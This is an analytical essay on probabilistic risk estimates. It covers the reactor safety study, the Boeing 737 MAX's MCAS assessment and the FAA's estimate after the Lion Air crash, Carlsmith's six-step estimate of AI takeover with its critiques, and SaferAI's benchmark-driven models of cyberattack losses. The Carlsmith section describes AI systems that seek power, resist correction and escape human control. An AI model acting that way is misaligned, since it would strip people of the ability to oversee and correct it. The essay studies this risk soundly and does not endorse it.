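The operating record is an imperfect test of the study's estimate. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to equipment, control rooms and training, so most of the 5,000 reactor-years come from plants that were safer than those of 1975. Rasmussen's team had warned against applying its figure to the reactors of 2000.

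Reactors of the same general type, which excludes Chernobyl's, have run for perhaps 15,000 reactor-years worldwide and have had two accidents with melted cores. The second was at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, where three cores melted. An earthquake cut the grid connection, then a tsunami flooded the diesel generators. The sequence resembles the power cut that Rasmussen's team had analyzed, except that one natural event disabled both supplies. The team had mentioned tidal waves, but expected them to add little to the risk at American sites.

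### Whether the study failed

The earthquake estimate is the best evidence that the study understated its uncertainty. The team claimed the estimate was accurate within a factor of 10, but it was off by far more than that if the 1990 figures are anywhere near right. For both this estimate and the control-rod figure, the team derived a fairly precise number from two extreme assumptions, with no evidence about where the truth lay between them.

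The overall figure held up better than some of its parts, but this supports the study's error bounds less than it seems to. The 1975 team estimated the combined frequency of the two main accident sequences at Peach Bottom at about 3 in 100,000 a year. In 1990, the estimate for all internal failures together was about 2 in a million a year, while the estimate for fires alone was about 1 in 80,000. The total stayed within the old range partly because one large overestimate offset an underestimate elsewhere. Nobody could have counted on that in 1975, and a range that contains the right total because errors offset each other is a poor guide to which pump or valve needs attention.

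The argument for the study is that its inputs were written down. Lewis's group could identify the control-rod formula, calculate the result with a different average and compare both results with a failure in Germany. They could not do this with the experts' 1957 estimate of one in a million. The check valves are an even better example, because engineers could reduce the danger from them without knowing whether the true rate was 4 in a million or ten times that.

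Even so, correction was slow. Lewis and colleagues found the calculations very hard to follow and criticised some NRC staff for defending the control-rod figure long after it had become indefensible. The NRC later repeated the review's finding that the study's staff had failed to acknowledge some cogent criticisms and had evaded others. The study's most useful result, the ranking that put small leaks near the top, was not in dispute and had been in print for more than three years when the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island.

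## The Boeing 737 MAX: a changed input and an assumed pilot response

Unlike Rasmussen's team, which kept the inputs its critics disputed, Boeing changed an input to the safety assessment of its 737 MAX. It made the change a year before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, and did not redo parts of the assessment that depended on it. The MAX entered airline service in May 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

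Boeing assessed the danger of a fault before certification, and the FAA estimated it again between the two crashes. Both results depended on how reliably pilots would respond to the fault. The fullest public account of the two assessments is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but most of its figures come from Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

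### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots disabled the system.

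### Four seconds or ten

Before certification, Boeing's engineers had to judge how bad it would be if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. Aviation engineers classify failures by their consequences. They expect a catastrophic failure to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and a hazardous failure is one step below that. By convention, a hazardous failure should occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should also never be catastrophic.

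Boeing classed the MCAS failure as hazardous in the manoeuvre it tested, a tightening turn, but did not consider it severe enough to require a second sensor. The rating assumed that trained pilots, working together, would recognise the problem and switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing expected this to take about four seconds, the time FAA guidance allows for a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the motor keeps running.

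Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by November 2012. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds, could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed, and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether to raise the hazard class to catastrophic, "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough", but Boeing kept the lower class.

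The conventional limits show how much depended on this choice. Suppose MCAS misfires as often as the hazardous class allows, once in 10 million flight hours, and every slow crew crashes. Crashes then stay within the limit of one in a billion flight hours only if at most 1 crew in 100 is slow. In Boeing's simulator, one of the two pilots was slow. Two pilots are far too few to estimate the share, but if only 1 in 100 were slow, a pair would include a slow pilot just 2% of the time.

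Between 2015 and 2018 Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents. It told the House committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, said he learned of the result only while preparing for his interview with committee staff in 2020. When he approved MCAS, he also did not know that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

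The four-second figure had little evidence behind it in any case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times and noted that pilots may take much longer in real accidents (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, reported that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. In the Lion Air crash these included a shaking control column and false speed and altitude readings. Boeing's slow pilot had therefore failed under easier conditions than the airline crews faced.

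### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed, in conditions airliners rarely meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a new version that could act at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing's requirement sheets from July 2015 and March 2016 give the two limits.

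The change affected both the severity of a false activation and the range of flight in which one could occur. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing gave the FAA an overview of what it had and had not assessed:

| Part of the assessment | What Boeing did |
|---|---|
| Single and multiple failures | Finished the analysis before the redesign and did not repeat it |
| Description of an MCAS failure in the hazard table | Left the preliminary limits in place |
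| False reading from one sensor | Identified the case but did not analyse it, on "engineering judgment" |
| Loss of one sensor, then a false reading from the other | Did not try it in the simulator, because it considered the combination extremely improbable |
| Repeated false activation | Judged it no worse than a single one, and recorded the reason in an email outside the certification records |

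Boeing reached its conclusion about repeated activation in June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that the aircraft could gradually end up badly out of trim if the pilot fought MCAS. Participants in a meeting on 22 June agreed on a small change and no further flight tests.

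The larger limit made this judgment much more dangerous. Under the original design, two uncorrected activations would have moved the stabiliser by at most 1.2 degrees, less than half as far as a single activation could move it under the new limit. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations the control column became too heavy to move. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the Lion Air crash and four times before the Ethiopian one.

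Rerunning the assessment with the new angle limit might not have changed the hazard class if Boeing had still assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Six documents mention a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond. Four of them date from the day of the redesign or later, and they still rate the failure as hazardous in almost the same words. To get a different result, Boeing would have had to question the assumed response time as well as update the angle limit.

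### Who knew about the change

Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had seen the new MCAS during test flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes but certification engineers did not, Courthouse News reported. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover the lower speeds.

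The FAA had also delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. It initially kept approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated that to Boeing too in the last months before certification in March 2017. FAA certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the Lion Air crash, according to the inspector general's findings reported by Insurance Journal (2020).

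Boeing maintained that leaving the failure analysis unchanged broke no rules, because the redesign did not require a new evaluation. In a draft review of February 2019, FAA staff also found no violation, though they saw room for improvement. The House committee accepted that Boeing may have complied but concluded that the rules were inadequate. That conclusion seems right, because an assessor who is allowed to decide that a change needs no new analysis is relying on the same judgment that the analysis was supposed to check.

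### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA warned crews in an emergency directive that a false sensor reading could push the nose down, and referred them to existing procedures. FAA staff then used the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, to estimate how many more crashes to expect if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. According to the National Academies, the method's inputs include possible hazards, the age and use of the fleet, the statistical distribution of failures, and the outcomes of past events.

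The staff dated the analysis 3 December and presented it to an FAA review board in Seattle on 11 December. They assumed that the fleet would eventually reach 4,800 aircraft and, as the FAA later told committee staff, that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation. They estimated that, even with the directive in force, there would be 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths.

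Accounts differ on the length of that life. The House committee gives 30 years, The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives 40, and Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 45. All three give the same total number of crashes, so the average time between them ranges from about two to three years.

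Over 30 years, the fleet would fly 4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years, so the estimate comes to about one fatal accident per 9,400 aircraft-years. If the number of accidents is proportional to the share of crews that fail to respond, the FAA's figure also implies 15.4 / 0.01 = 1,540 false activations.

The next table applies the same proportional scaling to other shares. Its last column gives the chance of a crash between the board's meeting and the end of July 2019, the month by which the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix. This column assumes that 400 aircraft were flying on average.

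| Crews that fail to respond | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Average time between accidents | Chance of a crash before the expected fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 19 years | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 23 months | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 10 weeks | 24% |

MCAS clearly needed a permanent fix, and that decision did not depend on the exact share of crews that failed. According to The Columbian, the FAA's method requires at least a directive when the expected total exceeds 0.02 accidents. The estimate was 770 times that limit, and would have exceeded it unless fewer than about 1 crew in 77,000 failed.

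The FAA had to decide separately whether the MAX could keep flying until then. A 3% chance of losing another airliner within eight months is already hard to defend, but a 24% chance would be a far stronger reason to ground the fleet at once. That decision therefore depended on the share of crews that would fail, the input for which the FAA had the least evidence.

### Why the FAA let the MAX fly

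The FAA decided to rely on the directive until Boeing had fixed the software. An FAA representative told the Washington Examiner (*‘Clear from the beginning’*) that the agency had recognised an unsafe condition from the start and used the analysis to help choose a response. The representative added that such analyses often overstate the danger. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to committee staff, saying that pilots are part of the system and the FAA relies on them to do certain things.

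Boeing took the same position. In November 2018 its officials told the pilots' union at American Airlines that MCAS was not a "single-point failure" system, meaning one that a single fault can defeat, because a trained pilot was part of the system and served as the backup. They expected to finish the software changes in perhaps six weeks. A union representative objected that the Lion Air pilots had not even known MCAS was on the aircraft. On the same day that its leaders approved the redesign, Boeing had obtained the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

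The warning was the best argument for assuming that only 1 crew in 100 would fail. The Lion Air pilots had not received it, so later crews could be expected to do better, but how much better was a guess. In the two false activations known by then, both on Lion Air flights, one crew had landed safely and the other had crashed. Boeing had not yet given the FAA the results of its simulator test, which might have prompted the agency to choose a higher share.

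### What the second crash implied

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the 132 days between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. If deliveries were steady, the fleet flew about 113 aircraft-years in that time. At the FAA's estimated rate of one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years, the expected number of crashes was 0.012, which made the Ethiopian crash about a 1-in-80 event. If 1 crew in 10 had failed, the chance of at least one crash would have been about 11%.

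The rate of one crash in 113 aircraft-years is based on a single event, but the lower end of its 90% interval, calculated with the method used for the reactor record, is about one crash in 640 aircraft-years, still about 15 times the FAA's rate. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports that industry officials, working from unofficial data, put the rate for the full period before the grounding at roughly two fatal accidents per million flights. The previous generation of the 737 had one per 10 million.

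A rough check suggests that the FAA misjudged how pilots would respond, rather than how often false activations would occur. The 1,540 false activations implied by its estimate amount to about one every 94 aircraft-years. If the fleet grew steadily before the first crash, the MAX had flown some 290 aircraft-years by March 2019, so the estimate implies about three false activations by then. Three are known, two on Lion Air flights and one on the Ethiopian flight. Two of the three crews crashed, whereas the FAA had assumed that 1 in 100 would fail.

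This agreement on the number of faults is weaker evidence than it looks, because the FAA already knew about the Lion Air flights when it made its estimate. The evidence against the assumption about pilots does not depend on those flights. The Ethiopian flight was the first known false activation after the directive, and its crew did not recover. One flight cannot establish what share of warned crews would fail, but it made the assumed rate of 1 in 100 very hard to believe.

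The FAA revised its analysis only after the second crash. It completed the new analysis, based on the most likely cause of the Ethiopian accident, on 12 March 2019, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*. That evening its acting head, Dan Elwell, still said that the data gave no basis for grounding the MAX, although China, Britain and several other countries had already grounded it. The FAA grounded it the next day.

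### The dispute over the estimate

The House committee called the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly a gross overestimate, citing the simulator result. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX as soon as it had the estimate of 15.4 fatal accidents. He said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer, Marco News reported. The comparison is limited because the totals depend on the size and life of each fleet.

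Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, told the committee that in December 2018 the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident. He later acknowledged in written answers that the FAA had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that it had decided when it issued the directive that Boeing would have to change the design. The FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known about the analysis at the time. Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019, two months after the review board had seen the estimate, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to DeFazio as a "one-off".

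Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer who had carried out several such analyses, told The Columbian that the method takes something qualitative and makes it look quantitative. The decimal in 15.4 is misleading when a plausible change in one assumption multiplies the result by ten. But having a number made it easier to see that the case for letting the MAX fly depended on an assumption about how pilots would respond.

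Boeing's redesign of MCAS made the pilots' response less critical. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands among the safety issues to resolve. The new version uses both sensors. Engineers still do not know what share of airline crews would have failed to stop the old version in time, but fewer crews should now need to intervene.

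## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 people will permanently lose power to AI systems they can no longer control. Carlsmith, an analyst at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, split the event into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5%. The FAA had two earlier flights to go on when it guessed how many crews would fail to respond, but Carlsmith had no earlier cases. Every input is his own judgment, and he called the result highly unstable.

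### The six premises

Carlsmith focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what power over people would let them do. Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek power and to resist correction, whereas contamination from a reactor accident is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

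Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last three columns show how the product changes if only that probability changes.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product if 10 points lower | Product if 10 points higher | Product if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
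| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (capped at 100%) | 5.4% |
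| All six together | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% | 100% |

As in the reactor study's event trees, the chance of the whole sequence is the product of these conditional probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

The estimates for the two premises at 40% could change the most. For premise 3, Carlsmith expects that it would be very hard to remove every tendency to seek power, because developers select AI systems for their behavior without directly controlling or understanding their goals. But a system only has to behave well in the conditions it encounters, and he thinks selecting strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He is also unsure how often a dangerous system would look safe enough to deploy.

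For premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that governments and companies might well respond in time. But if the damage had reached that level, people would already have failed to act on earlier warnings.

The product leaves out some routes to the same outcome. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

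### How far the estimate moves

Few people could defend any of these probabilities to within 10 points. Lowering all six by 10 points gives a result of 1.6%, while raising them by 10 points, capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, about eight times as high. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high values, he got roughly 1% and 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

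The errors may well go in the same direction. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to control AI will probably assign too low a probability to several premises. Suppose each probability is equally likely to be 10 points too high or too low, with the last again capped at 100%. The mean of the product is 5.0% if the errors are independent and 7.1% if all six go in the same direction. Carlsmith tried a rough simulation and noted that sampling from distributions narrowed his range but missed some correlations.

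In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving reasons or new values for the premises. He could have reached 10% by raising every premise by about 7 points, or by raising only premise 3, from 40% to 80%. Expecting capable AI sooner would not have been enough alone, because raising premise 1 to 100% brings the product to only 7.9%.

The revision is therefore hard to use, because a reader who had replaced Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 with their own figure cannot tell whether to change anything else. Carlsmith had, however, asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly and said his main aim was to set out the arguments. His new estimate is also only just outside the range he had attributed to mood.

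### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to assign their own probabilities and told them, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that even rough numbers were better than words such as "plausible". Carlsmith published the responses as *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

David Thorstad put the risk of catastrophe at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, and Ben Garfinkel put it at 0.4%. Nate Soares agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5%, but called that figure much too low.

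Multiplying the steps makes such disagreements look larger than they are at any one step. Six equal steps of 61% give Carlsmith's 5%, and six of 40% give Garfinkel's 0.4%, so a difference of about 20 points at each step makes the final estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Thorstad's figure corresponds to just under 8% at each step, a much deeper disagreement.

### Bates's simulation

Carlsmith's main estimate used a single number for each premise, whereas Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used a range of opinions. Bates, a health economist, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund and posted it under the name Froolow. The fund, a philanthropy, put the risk at about 15% once such AI exists.

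Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but changed them to suit the contest, assuming that someone would build such AI, dropping the 2070 deadline, and separating loss of control from deliberate use of AI to kill everyone. The results are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

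In each of 5,000 runs, a computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers together, so a single run could combine answers from several people. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations.

About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% of runs gave a risk of 50% or more. The mean risk across runs was 9.65%. Bates's headline figure was only 1.6% because it was the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate this, the analyst converts each probability to odds (25% becomes 1 to 3), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. As in the control-rod calculation, averaging logarithms pulls the result towards the low values.

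The runs cluster at low values because each run multiplies its answers together, so one low answer makes the result small and even an answer of 100% cannot raise it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, but that the risk may be very high if we don't, so funders should pay for research into which kind of world this is. The most useful question to settle was whether people could stop an AI system that tried to take over, which corresponds to Carlsmith's premise 5. The self-described experts put the chance that people would fail at about three in four, while the other respondents put it at about one in two.

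### Which average, and whose uncertainty

Multiplying one pooled answer per question gives 18.7%, and Bates presented the fall from that figure to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously. But if the computer draws the answers independently, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however widely the answers vary. Multiplying the ordinary averages would therefore give the same 9.65% as the simulation's mean. The rest of the fall, from 9.65% to 1.6%, comes from reporting a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one.

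The same survey supports very different headline figures:

| Treatment of the 42 responses | Risk |
|---|---|
| One pooled answer per question, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each person's answers kept together, mean of the products | 17.3% |
| Answers mixed at random, mean | 9.65% |
| Answers mixed at random, highest and lowest tenth dropped for each question, geometric mean of odds | about 7% |
| Each person's answers kept together, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
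| Answers mixed at random, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Critics objected that a decision-maker needs the ordinary mean. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the chance of the event is 25%, and someone who bet on many such events would win about a quarter of the time. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, so someone who relied on it would turn down good bets.

There is a case for using the geometric mean to combine several people's overall forecasts of one event. Its supporters cite two large comparisons in which it was more accurate than the ordinary mean or the median. But averaging over the possible values of a risk is a different task. Bates replied that either average was defensible and that neither could replace the full distribution.

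The distribution can matter for decisions even when the mean stays the same. In Bates's analogy, nobody knows who wired a house, so its estimated chance of catching fire each year is 10%. The chance is 50% if a bad electrician did the work and 1% otherwise. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the house needs rewiring only if it is dangerous. The analogy depends on the owner being able to find out about the electrician. In the survey, low and high answers may simply reflect different people's judgments, with no comparable fact for research to uncover.

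Mixing answers from different people causes a separate problem. One critic imagined a forecaster who gives 10% to each of six steps and another who gives 99%. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for the first forecaster and 94% for the second, an average of 47%. If a simulation instead picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most runs combine low answers from one forecaster with high answers from the other, which neither forecaster believes.

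Bates replied that respondents' answers were only weakly correlated across questions, and that merging the most closely related steps barely changed the 1.6%. But the correlations matter, because keeping each person's answers together raises the survey's mean from 9.65% to 17.3%. Missing responses make this comparison slightly inexact. Bates considered an error of this size tolerable when the risk is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. This is a fair defence of the broad picture, but it does not justify using 1.6% as the headline estimate.

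It is also doubtful that a spread of opinions measures uncertainty. If all 42 people had given the same answers, the simulation would have shown no uncertainty, even if they were all guessing. The survey asked for single numbers, which some respondents said could not express their views. Bates acknowledged that the result describes what forum readers believe and is only as good as their judgment.

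A few extreme answers had a large influence on the headline estimate. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, about four at each end, were dropped, as a reader had suggested. Dropping them may not be justified, since an extreme answer can be right. But a forecast that more than quadruples when a few volunteers' answers are removed should not change anyone's view very much.

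### The charge against multiplying many steps

Some of Carlsmith's critics thought that the six-step format had pushed his estimate down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, had named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so each added step lowers the final estimate. Six steps at 90% each multiply to only 53%. People may also fail to fully imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had come true.

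That second mistake can be large. Suppose controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three dangerous steps has an 80% chance if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Before anything happens, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the chance of the second step rises to 68%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third rises to 76%. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76% gives the correct answer of 26%, about twice the first result.

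Two reviewers reported signs of this bias in their own answers. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. He accepted that the number of steps might have pulled his estimate down. Daniel Kokotajlo said his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his six answers, partly for this reason. Neither case shows whether the product or the direct guess was more accurate.

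Carlsmith had anticipated this criticism and agreed that these biases were possible, but he argued that a forecast with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some events do need many conditions, and a flaw in one method does not make another method better. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was already used to the original six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

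Carlsmith's answer is a convincing defence of the method, though it can't show that his own conditional probabilities are right. A list of safeguards that must all hold would create the opposite bias. Someone who gave each of six safeguards a 90% chance of holding, perhaps only because they were reluctant to say 98%, would put the risk of catastrophe at 47%.

### A network instead of a chain

Another entrant in the Future Fund contest replaced the single chain with a Bayesian network. In this network, whether anyone has a workable design for human-level AI affects several later propositions, including whether the system could escape human control. The modeller gave each uncertain input a range and ran the network 10,000 times for each year.

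The network estimated a 1.7% risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, and a 6.5% risk by 2100. The 2070 risk rises to 5.3% if someone has built such AI by then. Together, the two figures for 2070 imply only about a 32% chance that anyone builds it by that date.

This figure is low partly because the modeller used one input twice. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 already covered both whether APS systems would be affordable and whether anyone would know how to build them. The network treats affordability and a workable design as independent and gives each a 65% chance by 2070, so the chance of both is 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. If catastrophe requires both, using the 65% only once would raise the 2070 result from 1.7% to about 2.6%.

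The network also needed inputs that Carlsmith's chain did not. The modeller, who claimed no expertise in AI, gave a 50% chance that by 2070 the people deploying the system would be unable to understand its full capabilities, and a 20% chance that the surrounding systems would be vulnerable enough for it to cause a catastrophe. The modeller said the 20% could plausibly be as high as 50%, and wanted others to research that input more than any other.

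## A model of cyberattack losses driven by AI test scores

SaferAI, a research organisation, also uses Bayesian networks, but bases their inputs on an AI model's test results. When a more capable AI model appears, a user can enter its results and get a new estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine such risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each gives the expected damage in dollars a year.

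In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want such results to support claims like "if an AI model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". A regulator could compare the damage figure with a limit. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its current figures.

### Ten criminal groups

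SaferAI gives the most detail on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The baseline risk, without help from AI, is:

10 groups × 200 attacks per group × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

SaferAI got the 6.4% by dividing an attack into nine steps and multiplying their chances of success. Those chances average about 74%, and raising each by five percentage points would nearly double the overall chance, to about 12%.

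Data for these inputs are sparse because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Published averages for ransom payments differ by about a factor of four. This difference has a limited effect on the estimated total, because recovery accounts for $650,000 of the $815,000 that SaferAI expects an attack to cost. If SaferAI's ransom figure were four times too high, it would inflate the total by less than a fifth.

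The number of groups is harder to check. SaferAI's calculation of total ransoms doesn't test it, because it multiplies income per person by the roughly 3,000 people in this trade and would give the same answer with 5 groups or 50. SaferAI calculated that if all 3,000 earned as much as members of its ten groups, they would collect about $600 million a year, which is fairly close to one estimate of $813 million worldwide for 2024.

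### An AI model's hardest task

Murray and colleagues considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose Cybench and BountyBench. One of their criteria was that current AI models did not already solve nearly every task in the benchmark. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. SaferAI used the hardest version of BountyBench, in which the AI has to find a flaw without being told what to look for.

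The network's root is the hardest task on each benchmark that the AI model can solve. SaferAI assumes that the model can also solve every easier task. The root determines the distributions of the inputs that AI might change. The ransomware scenario has ten such inputs. Five depend on BountyBench: the number of groups, the attacks per group, and three of the nine steps. The other five depend on Cybench: two more steps, the chance that the victim pays, the size of the ransom, and the cost of recovery. Murray and colleagues concede that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

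SaferAI then had to decide which tasks represented the best AI of 2025. The top score on BountyBench was 12.5%, or 5 of 40 tasks. According to *BountyBench* (2025), OpenAI's Codex CLI achieved it with the o3-high model and up to three attempts per task. In SaferAI's own ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, the five solved tasks came 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14.

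On Cybench, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of 37 tasks, or about 20. SaferAI used a list of 42 tasks and counted the five untested ones as failures, which reduced the score to 48%. It assumed that the model could solve the 20 easiest tasks.

SaferAI had estimates for only some of the tasks, so it used the nearest one below the AI's level on each benchmark. For Cybench, this was the 19th task in the version with simulated experts and the 11th in the version with human experts, who had considered fewer tasks. The human version therefore starts from a weaker AI on that benchmark. For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues give the task used in the human version as the 13th in one place and the 16th in another. If it was the 16th, it was above the AI's level, and under their rule they would have used the 3rd.

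### From ranges to dollars

For each input and each test level, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. SaferAI fits a beta distribution to probabilities. This is a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of groups, it fits a PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b, and a mean of

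(a + 4m + b) / 6

Both curves have a fixed minimum and maximum, which prevents impossible values but rules out any loss above the maximum. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, extremely damaging attacks separately in future.

SaferAI asks for the most likely value because people find it easier to give than a mean, but multiplying the most likely values for each step does not give the most likely chance of completing the whole attack. At the current setting, the values for the nine steps multiply to 11%, while the most likely chance in the simulation is about 1.6%. The simulated figure is lower because several steps have ranges that extend much further below the most likely value than above it, so most draws include at least one low value.

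Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws every input from that expert's distributions. This avoids mixing different people's answers, which lowered the mean in Bates's survey.

Once the test level is fixed, the simulation still draws each input independently from a given expert's answers. It therefore misses some plausible links between inputs, such as more groups launching attacks when they become more profitable.

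### Nine specialists and five simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario, which has ten inputs with five test levels each, so every specialist had to make 50 estimates. After the first round, they discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, then gave their final estimates.

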